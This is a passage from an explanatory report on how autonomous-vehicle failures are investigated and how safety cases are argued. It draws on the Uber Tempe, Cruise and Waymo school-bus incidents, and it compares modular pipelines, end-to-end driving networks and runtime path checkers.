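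Outsiders can't settle much of this because the published version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted. The redactions cover, for example, the direction the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that even the number of exterior views the car's cameras can capture is blacked out, and asks what Cruise could gain by hiding it. Koopman assumes that the hidden parts don't contradict the visible ones, but advises readers to treat both reports as presenting Cruise in the best possible light.

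Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Uber's system had reported no sensor or system faults. Because the components in both crashes ran as built, a log that only recorded malfunctions would have been empty. Investigators needed records of what each system had detected and predicted.

### Waymo in Austin, 2026

The third case involved no collision. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so traffic in both directions had to wait. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

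The car then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

The question is useful evidence that the system had at least identified the right possibility. Without it, an investigator might have suspected that perception had missed the bus or its lights. The answer is harder to interpret, because "No" could have meant either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB has not published what images the worker had, how confident the car's own perception was, or how much weight the system gave to the reply. An edit test would help by rerunning the decision with "Yes" to see whether the car stays.

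Readers can also infer too much from the order of events. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported for Reuters that other vehicles passing the bus had prompted the car to ask its question. The NTSB wrote that three vehicles passed after the car stopped and that the car contacted the remote worker, but it did not say that the passing vehicles prompted the contact.

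Waymo had traced an earlier series of similar violations to a different cause. It explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars have features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus incorrectly determined that they were blocking it and moved on. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November.

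A bystander would see the same thing in both failures: a car stops for a school bus and then drives past it. But one failure came from a wrong prediction and the other from a person's wrong answer, so they need different repairs. Investigators can tell them apart only by using internal records. This is probably the best argument in the three cases for keeping readable intermediate states.

The recall did not end the violations. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, and the agency now wants to determine their causes. Some may resemble the January case, which the update for the prediction problem would not have prevented. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

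The NTSB released preliminary findings on the January incident on 3 March 2026, but it has not named a probable cause or issued the safety recommendations it plans. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that draws on Reuters and the regulator's filing, still described the investigation as open in mid-November.

### Reports on routine failures

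Serious incidents are rare, so someone who wants to know how often each stage fails might turn to disengagements, the moments when a test car leaves automated mode because the technology failed or the driver took over. California requires companies that test there to report them every year.

Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed the reports from 2022 and 2023 for the US Department of Transportation. Only 4% of them contained distinct descriptions, so most evidently reused stock wording. They also summarise an earlier study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, which discarded about 147,000 from two companies that had described every driver takeover as "operator takeover".

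Khan and colleagues attributed 24% of the disengagements with usable descriptions to prediction, 21% to planning, 17% each to perception and to general system problems, 11% to control and 9% to localisation. The remaining 1% had causes outside the driving system. Khan and colleagues caution that their categories mostly describe what the system did inadequately, not the root cause, so the figures may not provide the stage-by-stage accounting that pipelines are supposed to make possible. California gave companies no common categories, and much of the wording was repeated, so the percentages probably also depend on how a few companies with many reports phrased them.

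Human drivers started 86% of disengagements on average, some only out of caution, so a disengagement isn't always a failure. The NTSB's Tempe report also notes the criticism that a company can lower its disengagement count by making its system slower to give up control, which may make testing more dangerous.

Short descriptions also lose detail. A one-line report on the Tempe crash would probably have grouped its perception, prediction and planning faults under one heading.

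### Who holds the logs and who can read them

In all three cases the company held the logs. Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the relevant data and, on request, a playback of the sensor recordings. Investigators could check the car's speed and movements against separate recorders that Volvo had built into it, but those recorders held nothing about what Uber's software had perceived, so the table of labels rests on Uber's data. Staff from Uber and Volvo also belonged to the group that compiled the factual report on the automation. Outsiders could hardly have interpreted a private log format without their help, but this meant that investigators relied on the company they were investigating.

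Cruise was less forthcoming after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its remote contractors connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging her. One of them described seeing her thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Yet Cruise's incident team first classified the crash as minor. The first message that clearly described the dragging circulated among the company's crisis team at 3:45 the next morning.

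By the time Cruise met officials later that day, more than 100 people at the company knew. What each outside group learned varied:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or reported |
|---|---|
| San Francisco officials | The full video, with discussion of the dragging |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | A briefing that, according to the department, did not disclose the dragging |
| NHTSA | The full video file, but no discussion of the dragging at the meeting and no mention of it in the first two written reports |
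| Journalists | A video that ended at the moment of impact |

Quinn Emanuel attributed the problem at the California meeting partly to a poor internet connection. The department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in writing on 2 November, a month after the crash. The most important evidence was ordinary video, which an end-to-end car would also have recorded. A better object list would not have helped officials who had not been told about the dragging.

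Regulators with legal powers can demand far more. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo the month before the January incident, the regulator asked for several things about each school bus violation:

- video from the car, and of any help from remote staff;
- a rendering, in step with the video, of the car's planned paths and its forecasts for other road users;
- a short explanation of the decisions that led to the violation;
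- further views of perception or planning wherever the video did not make the behaviour clear.

Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it did not comply with the request. Such a request suits a system with separate outputs for perception, prediction and planning. The maker of an end-to-end car could supply the video and the planned path, but could supply forecasts only if its network also produced them.

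The regulator asked for Waymo's renderings and explanations but not for a working copy of the system, so it could not use an edit test to check whether the explanations were right.

Outsiders found out about many of these violations without any logs. NHTSA opened its first inquiry after a media report about a Waymo car that drove around a stopped bus. It judged then that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The Austin school district then documented 19 violations. In a November 2025 email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA cited that count and asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Shepardson reported that Waymo refused the district's request.

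The district could count violations but couldn't tell what caused them. Waymo was able to identify causes and linked 12 citations to the defect covered by its recall. People outside the company and the regulator can't easily reconcile such figures because, according to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's latest filing marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

The public's ability to check what happened depends more on who investigates and what they publish than on how the car's software is built. The NTSB published Uber's labels with times to a tenth of a second, so anyone can repeat the braking calculation for the Tempe crash. For the San Francisco crash, the public has a timeline taken from redacted reports that Cruise paid for, and for the Austin incident, it has the car's question and a one-word answer.

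## What modular structure contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A regulator deciding whether to allow a driving system on the road is more likely to read its safety case than the records that investigators read after something has gone wrong. If modular pipelines are easier to audit, their developers should find it easier to write a convincing safety case.

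### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. The developer starts with one top claim and breaks it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it.

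*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top claim in an automated vehicle's safety case, because no vehicle can reach zero risk. A product argument, about what the vehicle can do, and a process argument, about whether the company can build a safe one, support that claim.

Assurance 2.0, a newer method by Bloomfield and Rushby, adds defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail. The developer has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also adds side claims, which justify a step in the reasoning. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the developer replaces "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements". That step needs a side claim that the requirements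 are complete and correct. Uber's test car in Tempe could have met every requirement Uber wrote, but the side claim would still have been false because the car's software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

### A small safety case for the delivery robot

Suppose a developer wants permission to run the delivery robot at signalled crossings in one district during daylight. The top claim is that the robot poses no unreasonable risk to people when it crosses there. The developer and the regulator agree that this means at most one dangerous entry into the road per 100,000 crossings. In the pipeline version, the reasoner receives only the perception record.

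| Sub-claim | Evidence for the pipeline | Evidence for the end-to-end policy | Needs a defined perception output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has found the hazards | Hazard analysis and outside review | The same | No |
| Perception reports people, vehicles and signals accurately enough | Records scored against labelled footage | None that bears on the action | Yes |
| Given an accurate record, the reasoner enters only when it is safe | Many written records run through the reasoner | None | Yes |
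| Perception's remaining errors rarely cause a dangerous entry | Reruns of the reasoner with realistic errors | None | Yes |
| The whole robot rarely enters dangerously | Simulated and supervised crossings | The same | No |
| The robot stops in time once it decides to | Braking tests | The same | No |
| The developer will notice and fix problems after launch | Monitoring plan and incident reports | The same | No |

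Scores for an object list decoded from an end-to-end network would support a claim about the decoder, not about the robot's behaviour.

Each piece of evidence has its own defeaters. The perception scores mean little if nobody labelled footage with a low sun behind the signal. The tests with written records become weaker evidence if engineers later connect the camera to the reasoner, because a written record no longer contains everything that can affect the action. The supervised crossings may include too few rare combinations, such as a cyclist running a red light behind a parked van.

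Without the three middle rows, the end-to-end developer has to rely much more on whole-system tests, and these take a lot of crossings. If the true rate of dangerous entries is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent crossings is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below the limit, the developer needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p} = 300{,}000$$

crossings without a single dangerous entry. After retraining the network, the developer has to show that the old results still apply or start counting again.

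A pipeline developer can run 300,000 written records through the reasoner without road tests or camera images. If only the reasoner changes, the perception scores still hold. This reduces the work of testing, which is probably modular structure's main contribution to a safety case, but the whole system still needs to be tested.

### Why component claims do not add up

Let $W$ mean that the record is wrong and $D$ that the robot enters the road dangerously. Then

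$$P(D) = P(W)\,P(D \mid W) + P(\text{not } W)\,P(D \mid \text{not } W).$$

Perception tests estimate $P(W)$, and tests of the reasoner on accurate records estimate $P(D \mid \text{not } W)$. Neither measures $P(D \mid W)$, the share of wrong records that lead to a dangerous entry.

Suppose perception produces a wrong record at one crossing in 1,000 and the reasoner never errs when the record is accurate. If one wrong record in ten leads to a dangerous entry, the robot enters dangerously once in 10,000 crossings, ten times the agreed limit. To meet the limit, no more than one wrong record in 100 can lead to a dangerous entry. That fraction depends on both which mistakes perception makes and how the reasoner responds to them, so no claim about one stage alone can show that the robot meets the limit.

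The perception and reasoner tests also have to define error the same way. Suppose perception places every cyclist within half a metre of where she was when the camera took the image, but delivers the record 0.4 seconds later. The reasoner passes its tests as long as positions are accurate to within 1 metre. A cyclist riding at 6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres during the delay, so her recorded position could be off by 2.9 metres when the reasoner acts. The robot can then pull out in front of her even though both stages passed their tests.

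A safety case for a pipeline must show that perception and reasoning work safely together. The developer has to define the interface between them exactly, including timing and what counts as an error, show that perception errors in service stay within the range used to test the reasoner, and check the result by running the stages together. The developer can make this argument only because the stages have an interface. An end-to-end policy avoids this kind of mismatch between stages, but it also has fewer places to test.

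Chen and colleagues find a similar gap in the research. They describe a framework for estimating the reliability of machine-learned components, but note that it doesn't fully cover how arguments about individual components fit into a safety case for the whole system.

Learned components add another difficulty. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases divide a system into parts whose behaviour engineers specify in advance and understand well. Developers of large AI models discover many of the models' abilities only after training, and a supplier may update a model without the system owner's control. If the robot's reasoner is a language model hosted by another company, an update could invalidate the tests with written records even if the interface is unchanged.

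### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. According to Loba and colleagues, it gives criteria for deciding whether a safety case is acceptable, but no process or requirements for constructing the argument. A developer could organise the case around modules, situations or something else.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, which Chen and colleagues attribute to limits in perception, decision-making or the specification itself. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco were of this kind, since the components in both cars ran as built. Loba and colleagues draw on the standard to divide the remaining risk between known and unknown scenarios. A perception record helps a developer learn why a known scenario is dangerous, but a developer can also test an end-to-end car in the same scenario.

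ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, it includes identifying hazards specific to AI, checking the quality and coverage of training data, monitoring the system in use, and defining the boundaries and interfaces of AI components. A whole driving network can count as one component, with sensor data going in and a planned path coming out, so even the last item can be met without splitting the network into modules.

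AMLAS is a method for building safety arguments about machine-learned components, using evidence from every step from data collection to deployment. It suits components with narrow jobs. A developer can require a pedestrian detector to find people at 30 metres and then collect evidence that it does. An end-to-end driving component has to meet the much broader requirement of driving safely, so its argument becomes most of the vehicle's safety case. Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work and for focusing on development more than on systems that keep learning in use.

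As these papers describe them, none of the four requires a separate perception stage. Chen and colleagues add that developers of end-to-end systems can't rely on standards alone, because such new technology lacks validated standards. They may use the design, but they have less precedent for showing that it is safe.

### Rules on safety cases and recorded data

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and are at least as safe as a competent human driver. The rules also require in-service monitoring and an in-vehicle data storage system.

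Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Siddartha Khastgir, one of Chen's co-authors, calls the approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). If so, the rules favour whoever can supply convincing evidence, whatever the system's architecture, which may still give pipelines a practical advantage.

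The forum adopted UN Regulation 185, under which authorities approve vehicles, and a Global Technical Regulation, which leaves more to each country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), signatories are expected to start bringing some or all of the latter into national rules, but may decline if they give their reasons in writing. Connected Automated Driving wrote in July that the rules would take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The two dates may refer to different texts.

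The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all endorsed the rules. The EU already had a 2022 regulation under which, according to Loba and colleagues, manufacturers are expected to provide a safety argument. British endorsement matters for future approvals, but it doesn't show what British law now requires of a safety case. In the United States, endorsement alone doesn't oblige a company to submit one. In a January notice, NHTSA asked how the American position on the draft should relate to "any future domestic actions". NHTSA has also asked to renew its incident reporting requirements for three years in a streamlined form. Incident reports describe failures after they happen, so they don't provide the advance argument for safety that a safety case requires.

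An auditor depends heavily on the data a vehicle is required to store. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February 2026 proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK about "detected objects" in the data storage rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May proposal to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. That interval would have covered the 5.6 seconds in which Uber's car kept relabelling the woman in Tempe, but not most of the 38 seconds for which the Cruise car had been tracking a pedestrian.

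Any car with cameras can store images. A requirement to store detected objects would be harder for an end-to-end car to meet, because its maker would have to add a decoder. The car could then comply by storing an accurate object list that its planner never used. These proposals don't settle what the adopted rules require of a car with no object list.

Work on the rules continues. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, European Commission papers from October 2026 list testing safety cases and generating evidence among the items that need further consideration. Rules for delivery robots may take longer still. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups concluded these robots might need their own vehicle category.

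### Two safety cases for end-to-end driving

SimLingo is a VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator, follows instructions from a user and comments on its own driving. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built part of a safety case for it with a method they call RAISE:

1. List what the system has to do. SimLingo has five functions, including processing camera information properly, reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions.
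2. List the situations in which it has to do them. There are nine, such as being at an intersection, overtaking and reversing.
3. Work out what happens in each situation if a function fails, rate how severe, likely and controllable the hazard is, and set a safety goal for the most serious ones.
4. Work out what should happen in each situation when the user gives a safe instruction. Ordinary hazard analysis has no such step.
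5. Turn the results into claims, using one template for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones.
6. Search the system's documentation for evidence to support each of the lowest claims.

For the delivery robot, one resulting claim might be that it refuses the instruction "cross now" while the signal is red. An auditor can test this without access to a perception record by giving the instruction at a red signal and watching whether the robot moves. Each template can also catch failures that the other misses. For example, a robot that refused every instruction would satisfy the first template but fail the second.

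The safety case is still weak on perception. One of its goals is that camera information is processed properly, but Yu and colleagues develop only the goals about instructions in detail and leave inconsistencies in perception for future work. They don't explain how to show that an end-to-end network that acted correctly had also understood the image correctly. SimLingo's commentary couldn't establish this without an edit test, because some driving models' words only weakly affect their steering.

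The paper supplies an argument structure and a hazard analysis, but no test results to support the top claim, which is also limited to a simulator. Part of the reason for accepting safe instructions is that SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which has little to do with harm on a real road.

Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, applied Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, Wayve's single-network driving system. They break down the company's work instead of the car's software, dividing development into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and then into 15 stages. Each stage has five sub-cases on its people, tools, methods, materials and organisational environment, and five more on how well the company has checked each of these. A complete case would have at least $15 \times 10 = 150$ sub-cases, and they work through three groups of them.

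| Subject | Evidence | How someone checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Documents on where and how the car should drive, change logs | Reviews, audits and a score for dataset quality |
| Testing staff | CVs | Reports on qualifications and experience |
| Methods after deployment | Descriptions of monitoring, incident analysis and updates | Audit reports |

This is a process argument, in Loba and colleagues' terms. It could show that Wayve has competent testers and keeps its requirements in order. A regulator should care about both, since in Tempe the NTSB faulted Uber's risk procedures and supervision as well as its software. But none of the evidence in these three groups shows how well the car drives, and a modular car's developer could submit the same kinds of CVs and audit reports.

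Running driving tests is one of the framework's 15 stages, but the example for that stage covers who runs the tests and omits the results. The worked tables also list no defeaters, although defeaters are one of the main reasons to use Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their current criteria are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

Both papers show that a developer can divide a safety case into parts without dividing the driving software. But a pipeline developer can test perception and reasoning separately, and neither paper offers a substitute for those tests, so they don't show that the safety case for an end-to-end system can be as well supported as one for a pipeline.

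### What Waymo, GM and Mobileye claim

Three companies that sell or operate automated driving technology argue that some structure makes a system easier to validate. All three have a commercial interest in the designs they recommend, and none supports its statements below with an experiment comparing designs.

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, promotes a modular architecture that separates perception, decision-making and planning. In *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* (2026), it argues that this architecture "tends to align more naturally with regulatory requirements". The UN rules support that claim only indirectly. They require the kind of structured evidence that modules make easier to produce, but they don't appear to require modules.

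GM makes a similar case for a different design. In *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), the company's director of onboard autonomy says that traditional modules are certifiable because engineers can verify each one independently, but that they adapt poorly to new places and rare situations. GM therefore trains a shared network end to end and adds decoders that produce readable objects and maps. The planner receives those outputs and the network's learned embeddings. Agarwal promises "clearer attribution when something goes wrong", but, as with Waymo's hybrid, correct objects wouldn't show that the planner had based the car's path on them. Mobileye and GM both call their designs "compound AI", and an auditor can't tell from the label whether the planner depends on the readable outputs.

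Waymo criticises both highly modular and purely end-to-end designs. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an early approach with many small specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" that became unmaintainable, and warns that pure end-to-end systems risk failures nobody can explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end driving falls short of the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has more driverless experience than most, and says it tried the same tools. But Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also favour Waymo over newer rivals. Tesla and Wayve, which chose end-to-end training, draw the opposite conclusion from their own experience.

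### Checking the path without explaining it

Waymo addresses the black-box problem with a separate AI-based system on board that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The system blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Let $\tau$ be the proposed path, $e_c$ the checker's information about the surroundings, and $C$ the check. A simple system of this kind would follow

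$$\text{path driven} = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } C(\tau, e_c) = \text{pass} \\ \tau_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the fallback might be to stop.

Suppose the delivery robot's network mistakes a green advertisement for the signal and proposes to cross. The checker has the signal recorded as red, rejects the path and keeps the robot on the kerb. Nobody has to know about the advertisement. The claim "the robot never enters the road on red" needs only four sub-claims:

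- The checker applies its rule correctly.
- Its information about the signal is right.
- The fallback is safe.
- No command reaches the wheels without passing the check.

None of them concerns why the network proposed a path, so the claim can hold even if nobody understands the network. If the developer retrains the network and leaves the checker alone, much of the evidence still applies. Agarwal objects that putting guardrails around an end-to-end model doesn't fully solve the problems of inspecting and validating it. The objection is right about inspection, since rejecting a path doesn't explain why the network proposed it. But a good checker makes some safety claims easier to validate because they no longer depend on that explanation.

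The checker gives less protection if it tends to fail when the network does. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous entry once in 1,000 crossings and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 100. If those failures are independent, the robot enters dangerously once in 100,000 crossings, which just meets the agreed limit. But suppose half of the dangerous proposals come from a missed pedestrian, and the checker uses the same faulty perception. It then misses all of that half and one in 100 of the rest, or 50.5% in total, so the robot enters dangerously about once in 2,000 crossings.

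Waymo calls its checker independent, but its earlier post about the driving model says that the model that generates the car's paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation", which suggests that the separation isn't complete. An auditor would need to know how much of the checker's information comes from that model and how often both miss the same thing, but neither post gives these figures.

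A hybrid car's perception record can also support a safety claim if the checker depends on it, even when the record can't explain the planner's decisions. To apply a rule about red signals or distances to pedestrians, the checker needs the signal's colour and the pedestrians' positions in a defined form. An auditor can test this dependence by adding a pedestrian to the checker's input, leaving the proposed path unchanged, and seeing whether the checker now rejects the path.

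Such a claim covers only what the rules and the record can express. If the system wrongly concludes that a school bus's signals are off, a check against traffic law will find no violation. If neither the record nor the rules include police officers, the checker will not stop the robot when an officer waves it back. Stopping is a safe fallback on the kerb but may be dangerous halfway across the road, so the developer has to argue separately that the fallback is safe in each place where the checker might intervene.
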